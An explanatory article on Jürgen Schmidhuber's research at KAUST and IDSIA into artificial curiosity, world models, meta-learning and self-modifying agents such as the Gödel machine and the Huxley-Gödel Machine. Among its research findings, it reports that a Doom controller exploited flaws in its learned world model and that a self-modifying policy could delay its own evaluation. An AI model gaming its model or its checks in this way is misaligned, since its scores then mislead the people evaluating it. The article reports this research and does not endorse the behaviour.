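# Jürgen Schmidhuber's research programme at KAUST on curiosity, world models, meta-learning and self-improvement

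## The research programme Schmidhuber brought to KAUST

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist best known for work on neural networks, in particular long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1990s design used in smartphone speech recognition and machine translation. Schmidhuber also studies machines that improve their own way of learning, a much less settled subject than LSTM. That work began with a 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. It continued at IDSIA, a Swiss AI lab in Lugano, and since 2021 it has also been based at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia.

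KAUST announced in September 2021 that Schmidhuber would direct its Artificial Intelligence Initiative from October 1. Arab News' *Who's Who* (2021) described the job as recruiting faculty, developing teaching programmes and finding partners in Saudi Arabia's public and private sectors. KAUST's staff profile, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, now lists him as a professor of computer science, the head of a research group, and co-chair of the Center of Excellence for Generative AI, which KAUST launched in September 2024.

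*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) credits funding from a Swiss National Science Foundation grant, but the profile names no grants for the KAUST years. In *Hiring Faculty, PostDocs, and PhD Students in AI at KAUST*, Schmidhuber (2021) wrote only that the university and its surroundings were offering "enormous resources", which suggests university funding of an unknown amount.

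Schmidhuber has kept his Swiss post as scientific director of IDSIA alongside the KAUST chair, according to the European Commission's biography *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. On September 24, 2026, the Tokyo firm Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he would also be its Chief Scientific Advisor, while keeping his existing positions. His role includes work with the firm's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which it set up to redesign AI development with the help of AI. He therefore has a commercial role in self-improvement research, which is relevant when reading his statements on the subject from late 2026.

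### Four ideas in one loop

The programme is built on an agent with two main parts. The controller chooses actions, and the world model learns to predict what the agent will observe next, given its actions. At a Tokyo symposium in October 2026, Schmidhuber traced both parts to a diagram from 1990 (Sakana AI, 2026). In that diagram, the controller also receives the reward as an input, so it can observe how well it is doing.

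An agent with a good world model can plan by trying out actions inside the model and picking those with the best predicted reward. A new model is untrained, however, and someone has to choose the experiences that will train it. Artificial curiosity lets the agent choose them by rewarding it for what it learns or can expect to learn, as well as for finishing tasks. The oldest version rewards the agent's controller where the model's predictions fail. A later version, which Schmidhuber (2007) summarises in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, rewards the controller when the predictions improve.

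The learning method has been fixed in the work described so far. Meta-learning means learning a better one. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, uses the term strictly. He does not count a network that recognises new images faster because it trained on other images, since it has only transferred knowledge. An agent would qualify if training on a hundred mazes gave it a better rule for learning the next one.

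Self-modification then puts the learning rule inside the code that the agent can rewrite. The result is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system improves itself, including the part that makes the improvements. With a better learning method, the agent builds a better world model from the same experience. The better model shifts the agent's curiosity towards what it can still learn, and the new data feed the next round of changes. The reward input matters throughout, because a network cannot learn to use its errors better without access to them.

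Schmidhuber joined the parts in one system between 1997 and 2002. Two self-modifying policies jointly proposed experiments, in the form of small programs with a yes-or-no outcome, and bet against each other on the result. The winner took reward from the loser, so each policy gained from experiments that surprised the other. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) went further in theory, proposing a Gödel machine, explained below, as the action selector of a curious agent. But the two founding papers on self-modification contain neither a curiosity reward nor a separate learned world model. The loop is a fair account of how the ideas fit together, but it describes what most of the early papers built less accurately.

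### Since 1987, in Schmidhuber's telling

The account of this work as one continuous programme comes largely from Schmidhuber himself. It begins with his 1987 thesis, whose title ends in "The meta-meta-... hook". Genetic programming breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping the fitter ones. The thesis applies this method to itself: programs on a second level evolve better ways of breeding programs on the first, a third level does the same for the second, and so on. Another chapter proposes self-referential learning mechanisms for maximising reward.

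Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, calls these the first concrete RSI algorithms. The essay acknowledges that the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, though without an algorithm, and that Richard Bellman discussed "metapolicies" in 1967. The priority claim depends heavily on the word "concrete". It also depends on "autonomous", since Schmidhuber's papers cite a self-modifying learner that Douglas Lenat published in 1983 and distinguish it from his work because it needed human help.

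Schmidhuber has also changed the label. His 2020 essay gives nearly the same history under the heading of meta-learning, and in 2026 many of the same sections are labelled RSI. The 1997 paper already uses the term "incremental self-improvement", and the slides of his 2017 talk, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, list "concrete algorithms for RSI" from 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003, so it would be unfair to call this a relabelling after the fact. Still, Schmidhuber is the main figure in this history and has revised it more than once.

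Schmidhuber argues that "true RSI" has two requirements ("full" RSI would also need self-improving hardware). The learning algorithm must be written in a universal programming language with instructions that can change the algorithm's own code, and a surrounding framework must keep only the useful changes. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet. The second is hard because a change to a learning method may prove useful only much later, and Schmidhuber has proposed two rules for meeting it.

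### Keeping what speeds up reward: the success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm lets an agent change itself, then undoes the change if the rate of reward has not increased. The agent has a single life, and its clock never resets. Before any change to the agent's policy (all the adjustable parts that control its behaviour), the algorithm saves the old values on a stack. It also occasionally stores a checkpoint with the time and the total reward so far.

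Write R(t) for the total reward from birth to time t, and t₁, t₂, … for the checkpoints still on the stack, oldest first. After each check the following must hold:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward per time step since each checkpoint must be higher than the average since the previous checkpoint. If the newest checkpoint fails this test, the algorithm restores the policy as it was at that checkpoint, deletes the checkpoint and tests the one before it.

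A small example with invented numbers:

| Time | Total reward | Comparison of reward rates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | none yet | store a checkpoint, then make change A |
| 200 | 40 | since 100: 30/100 = 0.30; since birth: 40/200 = 0.20 | A stays; store a checkpoint, then make change B |
| 300 | 60 | since 200: 20/100 = 0.20; since 100: 50/200 = 0.25 | undo B |
| 300, second test | 60 | since 100: 50/200 = 0.25; since birth: 60/300 = 0.20 | A stays; store a new checkpoint |

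After change B, the agent still earned reward twice as fast as in its first hundred steps. B must be removed, though, because the agent earned reward even faster between changes A and B.

Two features make this a rule for meta-learning and not just for tuning. Time spent on learning is included in the total, so a slow learning procedure has to bring in enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. An early change also gets credit for all the reward that follows, including reward from later changes it helped make possible.

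The evidence for each change is weak because it comes from a single trial with no control group. If the environment happens to give more reward right after a bad change, the bad change stays. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming surviving changes will remain useful, which they call a generalisation assumption. Every surviving change is tested again at the next check. They promise neither the best policy nor any particular speed of improvement. In one of their two versions, the policy can even influence when the next check takes place, and so delay its own evaluation for a while.

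In their maze experiment, the algorithm undid a change that had made learning harder. An agent searched for programs that led to as many as seven goals in a 23-by-23 maze, each farther away than the last. After every success, the learner raised the probability of the instructions in the winning program. The simplest program for goal 5 skewed these probabilities so much that the program for goal 6, which differed in its final instruction, became hard to find. As the search continued without enough new reward, the success-story check failed and the algorithm restored the earlier probabilities. Over the entire run, the agent needed about 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 for the learner that never undid any. The team had tuned the learning rate for each version. Without such tuning, the plain learner failed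 at many settings where the learner with the algorithm still worked.

A second experiment comes closer to RSI. The agent ran programs in a simple machine-like language, in which one instruction changed the probabilities of instructions, including its own. Moving from easy functions to harder ones, it learned to compute (x + y − z)⁸ after roughly 10⁸ trials, while the team estimated that random search would need 10¹⁷. It made some 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. It also learned to modify itself more often early on and less often near the end, when little remained to learn. Some of the speed-up over random search must come from starting with easier functions, an advantage random search did not have.

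### Changing only after a proof: the Gödel machine

The second rule, used by the Gödel machine, requires a proof before any self-change. Schmidhuber's stated reason is that statistical evidence of past speed-ups cannot guarantee that a self-change was the best one available. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built formulas that refer to themselves to show the limits of formal proof.

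*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the program. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, the program's own initial text, what the designer knows about the environment (perhaps only a family of possible probability distributions), which inputs count as reward, and what computation costs. The usual rules of arithmetic and probability come on top. A program can contain its own description without circularity, much as some programs can print their own text. The last ingredient is a utility function, typically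 the expected sum of all reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, and r the reward at each step. The designer can set another goal, such as the best worst-case result, as long as it can be formalised.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. They can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording an observed piece of the machine's own memory, so no invalid step gets in. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of this form, for some moment t₁ slightly in the future:

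u(switch to the new program at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

If enough time remains before t₁, the machine hands control to the new program.

The argument for optimality depends mostly on the right-hand side, the value of not switching. If the machine does not switch, the old program keeps running and its searcher may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side already includes the value of all those later rewrites. A proof that switching has higher value therefore also proves that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls this the Global Optimality Theorem. Because the utility covers the machine's whole future, the same proof also accounts for the effects of later self-changes, so separate meta-levels are unnecessary. A rewrite may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

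"Optimal" here means optimal relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher the machine began with, and the axioms must be consistent. The resulting program need not be the best possible one. A Gödel machine with poor axioms might never change and still satisfy the theorem.

Some of the obstacles are theoretical. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, and it has to ignore those. Rice's theorem, that no general method can decide what arbitrary programs do, seems to limit the machine to trivial improvements. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. That seems a correct but partial answer. His other defence, that humans could not do much either where no proof exists, is weaker, because engineers often adopt changes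 based on tests, as does the success-story algorithm.

The practical obstacle is the time the search takes. At the start, each proof technique gets computing time in proportion to its prior probability, so the search takes on the order of the technique's own running time divided by that probability. Suppose the language has 50 equally likely instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 1 in 50²⁰, so the search may take around 10³⁴ times as long as the technique itself. Theorists can treat that factor as a constant and leave it out of their formulas, but anyone who wants to run the machine has to take it into account. The machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, and a proof for that may be easy, since it only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. But the slow searcher has to find the first such proof. Schmidhuber conceded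 in the 2007 overview that such universal methods did not yet give practical general problem solvers, because of their possibly large initial overhead.

The 2003 paper ends with the question of which theorems a designer should supply in advance so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. A stronger theorem prover would shorten the search, perhaps by a lot, but it would not supply true axioms about an open environment, and a proof from false axioms can't reliably show what a rewrite will do there. Later systems in this line, including KAUST's Huxley-Gödel Machine, don't require proof and return to testing changes.

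## Curiosity and world models

The success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine determine which changes an agent keeps, while artificial curiosity guides where it looks for new experience. The first version of artificial curiosity had a serious flaw, and much of the later work went into fixing it.

### From prediction errors to saved bits

In the 1990 arrangement, the controller and the world model are competing neural networks. Training reduces the model's prediction errors, while the controller earns reward in proportion to them. In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) treat the controller's actions as questions ("What happens if I do that?") that the model learns to answer. Once the model has learned an answer, repeating the question earns the controller no reward, so it has to try something else.

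This works well where an action always has the same result. But the agent may come across a television showing white noise. No model can predict the next frame, so the error stays high however long the model trains, and the controller can collect reward forever by standing in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. A pattern that is merely too complicated for the model has the same effect.

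Schmidhuber's 1991 repair was to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| What the agent watches | Error before training | Error after training | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A learnable pattern | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The 1991 system estimated progress with an extra network, which learned to predict how much the world model would change. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that noise changed the model's weights without much lasting effect, and that the extra network could learn this. A 1995 version measured how much each observation changed the model's probabilities. By this measure, a model that raises its probability for an outcome from 50% to 90% gains about 0.53 bits of information. A model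 predicting fair coin flips stays at 50% and gains nothing.

A falling error can still be misleading, because a large enough network can memorise noise it has already seen. Compression progress deals with this by also counting the model's length. In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) adds the bits needed to specify the model to the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions. Memorising 1,000 random bits saves 1,000 bits of corrections but makes the model about 1,000 bits longer, so the total barely changes. Newton's law of gravity reduces the total because it takes few symbols to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple.

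What counts as noise still depends on the learner. The digits of pi look random to a statistical predictor, although a short program generates them, so an agent with a weak learning method would lose interest in pi too early. Schmidhuber also assumed, without showing it, that understanding the past better can only help with later tasks, and in the 2008 paper he set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

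Two papers from 2022, on which Schmidhuber lists KAUST and his co-authors list IDSIA or Google Research, developed these ideas further. Herrmann and colleagues let the controller design whole experiments. It generates the weights of a small network, which acts in the environment for a while and then outputs yes or no. The world model predicts that answer beforehand. A small penalty for each time step favours quick experiments. In a simulated force field, such experiments helped an agent find a goal that gave no reward until the agent reached it. The simulation had no randomness, so the team could safely use plain prediction error as the reward. They separately tested "thought experiments", which run without interacting with the environment.

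In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022) addressed the problem of noise. Their agent trains more than one predictor of long-run outcomes, and its curiosity reward is the predictors' error multiplied by their disagreement. When the outcomes are pure noise, the predictors converge on the same average, so the reward disappears even though the error remains. They tested the agent on a "diabolical lock" with 100 stages and ten actions at each, only one of them correct. Correct moves brought a small penalty until the end, and random play would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. After 20 million frames, the agent had reached the last stage in all ten runs, while a standard method that rewards unfamiliar observations had reached stage 46 on average.

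### Predicting progress before paying for it

All of these measures assess a learner's progress after it has trained. A self-improving system with a million possible tasks needs to estimate beforehand which ones will help it improve. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) examine how far such progress can be predicted. Both list IDSIA and KAUST as affiliations.

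Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that training a network to make the forecast, much as in 1991, is difficult because what is interesting changes as the learner learns, each training example for the forecaster may require an entire training run, and improvements are hard to trace to the data that caused them. They instead look for a signal in the record of past progress.

They treat everything the learner has seen, plus the new object, as one string of bits. A description of the string consists of a model of its regularities and the leftover bits that pick out this string from all the others the model allows. The model can always memorise one more bit of the string by growing one bit, which shortens the leftover part by one bit and leaves the total length unchanged. A breakthrough, or "drop", happens when a somewhat larger model shortens the leftover part by more than the model grew.

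Stagnation length measures how far the search has gone since the last drop. If it has covered models of up to t bits, and the last drop came at m bits, the stagnation length is t − m. For a string of n bits, the chance of any further drop is

P(further drop) = 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

The main term is 2⁻³, or 12.5%, for a stagnation length of 3, and 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, for a length of 10, which is 128 times smaller. By this measure, a learner should nearly always prefer the first object.

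Those percentages are uncertain because the O(log n) term stands for a correction of unknown size that can grow with the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, and a correction of 20 in the exponent would far exceed the difference between 3 and 10. The formula becomes informative when the stagnation length is much larger than log n, so the example shows the rate of decline but shouldn't be used as a forecast for any real dataset. The lengths are measured in bits of model complexity, not training steps.

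The result depends on a prior, an assumption about what kinds of strings the world tends to produce. The paper compares three, here with a current best description 100 bits longer than the largest model examined so far:

| Prior | How the world makes strings | Chance of another drop | Average saving if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Random typing produces the string itself | Falls as 2^(−stagnation length) | About 2 bits |
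| Algorithmic | Random typing produces a program that prints the string | Falls at the same rate, but is about 99 times higher | About 50 bits |
| Speed | As for Algorithmic, with a penalty for slow programs | Close to zero | About 50 bits |

In this example, the expected further progress (the chance of a saving multiplied by its size) is roughly 2,500 times as large under the Algorithmic prior as under the Length prior. The Speed prior gives such a low estimate because it assigns slow programs a very low probability, and only a slow program could produce any regularity the search has missed so far.

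Under the Length and Algorithmic priors, how recently the last drop occurred matters far more than the size and number of earlier drops. This is surprising because many practical curiosity methods rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement. The result would also matter for a system that must choose which agent to modify next.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the idea on three very simple kinds of computer. They ran about 120 million 2-Tag systems, which rewrite strings by fixed rules, and about 34 million starting patterns of Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. They also ran about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, using seven of the programming language's eight instructions. Each run had at most 100,000 steps. Where several programs produced the same output, they could see how much the length of the shortest one fell as they allowed more running time.

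In all three, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last progress grew. Results under the Speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect in small programs, but it doesn't show whether neural networks trained on real data behave the same way.

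The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute the quantities in the theorem. No general method finds the shortest description of a string. Translating model complexity into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run and grows faster than any computable function. A developer can only watch a substitute such as the training loss and has to assume, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber openly do, that the learner stays near the theoretical optimum. They also expect that in fields such as biology or weather, where each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles, a long history of progress would be a better guide than the latest drop alone.

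### Do language-model agents investigate?

Most current agents are language models with tools, and developers often describe their behaviour as curious or exploratory. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to this. The authors come from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Stanford and KAUST. They set out five commitments that an agent should meet before anyone calls it curious, with tests for the first four:

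| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Score the predictions against what happens |
| C2: Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task, because of what it observes | Compare it with a control agent that lacks the observations |
| C3: Act to learn | Choose actions partly because they should improve the predictions | Remove the curiosity signal and see if the preference disappears |
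| C4: Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations leave its context | Reset the context, once with the stored memory and once without |
| C5: Choose what to investigate | Set its own problem | None |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a domain someone has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody supplies the problem.

The argument against current agents is that they sample rather than investigate. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so new text in its context, the material currently available to it, changes only the input to a fixed function. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers and keeping the best, or searching through a tree of possible answers changes only how the agent samples from that function. Asked to study a new material, a sampling agent would produce varied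 hypotheses and test them in any order. An investigating agent would keep competing hypotheses, predict each experiment's result under each of them, run the experiment that best separates them, and revise the hypotheses.

Amayuelas and colleagues find different gaps in different systems. Some "curiosity" bonuses reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability, which measures the model's own output and gives it no information about the world. Reflexion and Voyager, two agents with long-term memory, store lessons or skills but never score predictions about their surroundings. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist work on problems that people have framed, yet Amayuelas and colleagues consider their work impressive, so useful discovery evidently doesn't require curiosity in this strict sense.

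The obvious objection is that agents can learn in context. An agent's predictions often improve as it reads the results of its actions, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that this can satisfy C1 and C2, but they reply that it does not by itself make the agent choose actions for what it will learn from them (C3), and that the improvement disappears when the context runs out (C4).

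The reply works against in-context learning alone, but less well against a whole agent, which may keep notes and may have instructions to pick the most informative experiment. WorldLLM, the paper's best example, meets the first four commitments by keeping and revising written hypotheses, without changing the model's weights. Plain prediction error worked better in WorldLLM than learning progress, which was hard to estimate, so the 1991 repair does not always help in practice.

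Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. This is weaker than their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously. They propose behavioural tests but do not run them, and results from C3 and C4 would do more to settle whether agents are curious than further argument over what "curiosity" means.

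### Training inside the model

Curiosity-driven exploration collects data for a world model, which the controller then has to use. In the early systems, the controller used the model to simulate the future one step at a time. In a 2015 report that contained no experiments, Schmidhuber proposed a more flexible approach in which extra connections would let a small controller send signals into a large world model and read signals back, so that it could learn to extract useful information and ignore the rest. The controller would first learn from new trials while the model's weights stayed frozen, and the model would then train on the enlarged history in a "sleep phase", with the two steps alternating.

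*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described a simpler system that stayed closer to the early designs. The work came from Google Brain, NNAISENSE and IDSIA, three years before Schmidhuber moved to KAUST. One network compressed each video frame into a few dozen numbers, and a second predicted a range of possible next frames. In a car-racing game, this world model had nearly five million parameters, while the controller that chose the actions had 867. The system averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, and 900 counts as solving the game. When the controller did not receive the second network's internal state, the average fell to 632.

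In a second game, based on Doom, the controller had to dodge fireballs and trained entirely inside the world model. In the first attempts, it found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. Its access to the model's internal state made such flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the general problem as an agent that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

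Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulation more random, using a setting called temperature. Scores are the average number of time steps survived, with 750 needed to solve the task:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers that looked almost perfect inside the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Higher temperatures gave much better results, though scores at the best one still varied a lot between runs, and it could be identified only by testing controllers in the real game. A score from inside a learned model is therefore weak evidence of ability in the real environment.

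The curious controller of 1990 also seeks out places where its model is wrong, but it does so in the real environment, where each mistake produces data that can correct the model. A controller inside a frozen model exploits the mistakes without correcting them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model on 10,000 episodes of random play and left curiosity for future work. They suggested turning the model's prediction loss into a reward, which would bring back the noisy TV problem in any environment with real randomness.

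*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2018 system as a revival of the 1990 design, made practical by newer networks and training methods. That seems fair, except that the 2018 system omits the part of the 1990 design that chose its own data.

### A world model that acts as a computer

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, a joint project of Meta AI and KAUST, apply a world model to a computer's screen. Their long-term aim is for the network to replace the computer it imitates. The design has two steps:

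hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current screen, uₜ is the user's input and hₜ is the network's internal state. F updates the state, and G draws the next screen from it, with some randomness. When a user types a command, the network generates what the screen would probably show next, without an operating system to run the command.

The team adapted Wan2.1, an existing video generator. For text terminals, they used about 824,000 short clips from public recordings (about 1,100 hours) and about 128,000 cleaner scripted sessions. Training took roughly 15,000 H100 GPU-hours on the first set and 7,000 on the second. For desktops, they recorded about 1,400 hours of random mouse and keyboard activity and 110 hours in which Anthropic's Claude pursued goals. One full training pass took about 23,000 GPU-hours.

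On the scripted terminal sessions, the share of correct characters rose from 3% to 54% during training, and 31% of lines were exactly right. The output was often readable but far from reliable, since one wrong character can change what a command does. On the desktop, the cursor appeared in the right place 8.7% of the time when the network received coordinates, and 98.7% of the time when it received an image of the cursor already drawn in the right position, which made the task much easier.

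In the desktop data, 110 hours of goal-directed activity produced better video than either 1,000 hours of slow random activity or 400 hours of fast random activity. On a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, the scores were 14.7, 20.4 and 48.2 respectively. The choice of experience therefore mattered more than the amount. However, Claude produced the goal-directed activity by carrying out tasks, without a curiosity reward. The comparison therefore shows that random exploration is wasteful, but it doesn't show that artificial curiosity would do better.

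On 100 arithmetic problems typed into a terminal, the network answered 4% correctly. When the team rewrote the prompts without changing the network, it scored 83%. Zhuge and colleagues interpret the gain as better rendering. About half of the arithmetic captions in the training data had included the correct answer, to teach the network to draw it properly. A rewritten prompt can also contain strong hints or an answer that another system has worked out, so the network can copy "56" from the prompt onto the screen without multiplying seven by eight. The result shows that prompts can steer the network well, but the 4% is the better guide to its own arithmetic.

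All of these tests used recorded prompts and actions, so the network never had to respond to a live user whose next action depended on what it had just drawn. The team says that reliable symbolic work and the reuse of learned routines remain unsolved. They also want a mature version to keep its behaviour fixed in ordinary use and change only when explicitly reprogrammed. This is hard to guarantee in a machine whose programs and memory share one learned state, and the team has so far only proposed ways to achieve it.

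## Systems that modify their own weights and code

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed a network that could read and overwrite each of its own weights, so this line of work has long included the idea of a machine with program and memory in one learned state. Two papers from 2022 revived self-modifying weights. Schmidhuber lists both IDSIA and KAUST as affiliations on these papers, while his co-authors list only IDSIA. KAUST's larger contribution, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), searches over coding agents that edit their own source code, leaving the weights unchanged.

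### Networks that rewrite their weights

In an ordinary neural network, training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a layer whose output includes instructions for changing the layer. Its weight matrix W turns each input x into an ordinary output y, two patterns k and q, and a learning rate β:

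(y, k, q, β) = W φ(x)

W_new = W + σ(β) [W φ(q) − W φ(k)] ⊗ φ(k)

Here φ rescales a pattern so that its entries are positive and add up to one, σ maps the learning rate to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊗ builds a matrix by multiplying every entry of one pattern by every entry of the other. The update moves the matrix's response to k towards its response to q. W also contains the rows that produce k, q and β, so an update can change how later updates work.

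The team trained a network with such layers on six video games at once and tested it on new levels. The network scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, against 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. An earlier design, in which a fixed network updates the weights of a second one, scored 18.6, and results varied by nearly 2 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from weights that change during play, and little from self-reference. Gradient descent, the standard training method, still set the matrix's starting values.

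In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), Kirsch and Schmidhuber try to do without that outer optimiser. They first show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-referential network. Self-reference therefore adds no expressive power as long as an outer optimiser tunes the starting values, but it matters once nothing tunes them.

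Fitness-monotonic execution starts with a random network and keeps a pool of versions. It repeatedly picks a version, favouring those with higher average reward, and runs it for a while. The version changes its own weights as it runs, and the result joins the pool. After about 40 rounds, this produced a network that always chose the better of two slot machines, though random changes followed by selection worked just as well. The self-modifying networks improved faster than random changes did on the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart. When the better slot machine kept switching, the networks adapted only if they received the reward as an input, as Schmidhuber's 1990 diagram would suggest.

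Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection rule is itself a minimal outer optimiser. It probably is, because people chose the rule and the rule determines which changes get more running time. They call their experiments minimalistic. The follow-up, *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), returned to training the starting values. It replaced the attention layers of a Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, with self-referential matrices in order to learn a method for continual learning.

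### From weights to source code

Language models made a different kind of self-modification practical. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. The scaffold is ordinary software, so the agent can edit it like any other program.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. DGM replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks. It keeps every version that can still edit code, and to produce new versions it mostly picks parents with high scores and few children. In 80 rounds over about two weeks, DGM raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repair tasks from real Python projects. A comparison system that always used the original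 agent to make the edits stopped improving much sooner, which suggests that DGM's edits helped with later editing.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues published in the same year, edits the best version found so far. Both systems assume that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their argument is reasonable, since editing a scaffold is a programming task. But an agent may score well and still produce descendants that do not improve further.

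### How HGM chooses an agent to edit

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) evaluated each agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score. All eight authors list KAUST as an affiliation, and its Center of Excellence for Generative AI funded the work. The experiments cost about $5,000, including the runs of DGM and SICA.

HGM grows a tree from one simple agent. At each step, it either has an agent edit its own code, which adds a child to the tree, or gives an agent one more test task. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term the team took from the biologist Julian Huxley. The quantity that should guide the search is clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected quality of the best agent that a clade will eventually contain:

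CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′), over every a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

T is the current tree, a is the agent under consideration, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation E averages over the ways the rest of the search could go. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. The more general version applies U to whichever agent in the clade the search would select.

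Nobody can observe CMP during the search, so HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 3 of 20, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A is the better programmer, but its whole clade has passed only 9 of 30 tests, for an estimate of 0.30, while B's has passed 18 of 30, for an estimate of 0.60. HGM therefore gives B priority for editing.

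It makes the choice by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing promising options against uncertain ones. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the clade's record, and edits the agent with the highest draw:

Beta( τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures) )

At the start of a run τ is 1, which gives Beta(10, 22) for A and Beta(19, 13) for B. If these were the only two candidates, B would have the higher draw about 99 times in 100. A clade with few tests has a wider distribution, so it wins more often than its average suggests. As the budget runs down, τ rises and the draws move closer to the averages.

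HGM uses the agents' own records to decide which agent takes the next test. It would then pick A about four times in five, so it can keep testing A as a possible final answer while it makes new agents from B.

The estimate is an average, but CMP is defined by a maximum, so the estimate may be too low for a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones. HGM partly corrects for this by testing stronger agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The estimate also ignores the order in which successes came. That order might matter, because in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's analysis of compression, a long time without a breakthrough is a bad sign.

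Another rule lets HGM add an agent after N tests only if the tree holds no more than N^0.6 agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. If every new agent were given 60 tests, 800 tests would be enough for only 13 agents. HGM can also drop an agent that fails its first few tasks, whereas DGM and SICA complete a fixed round of tests first.

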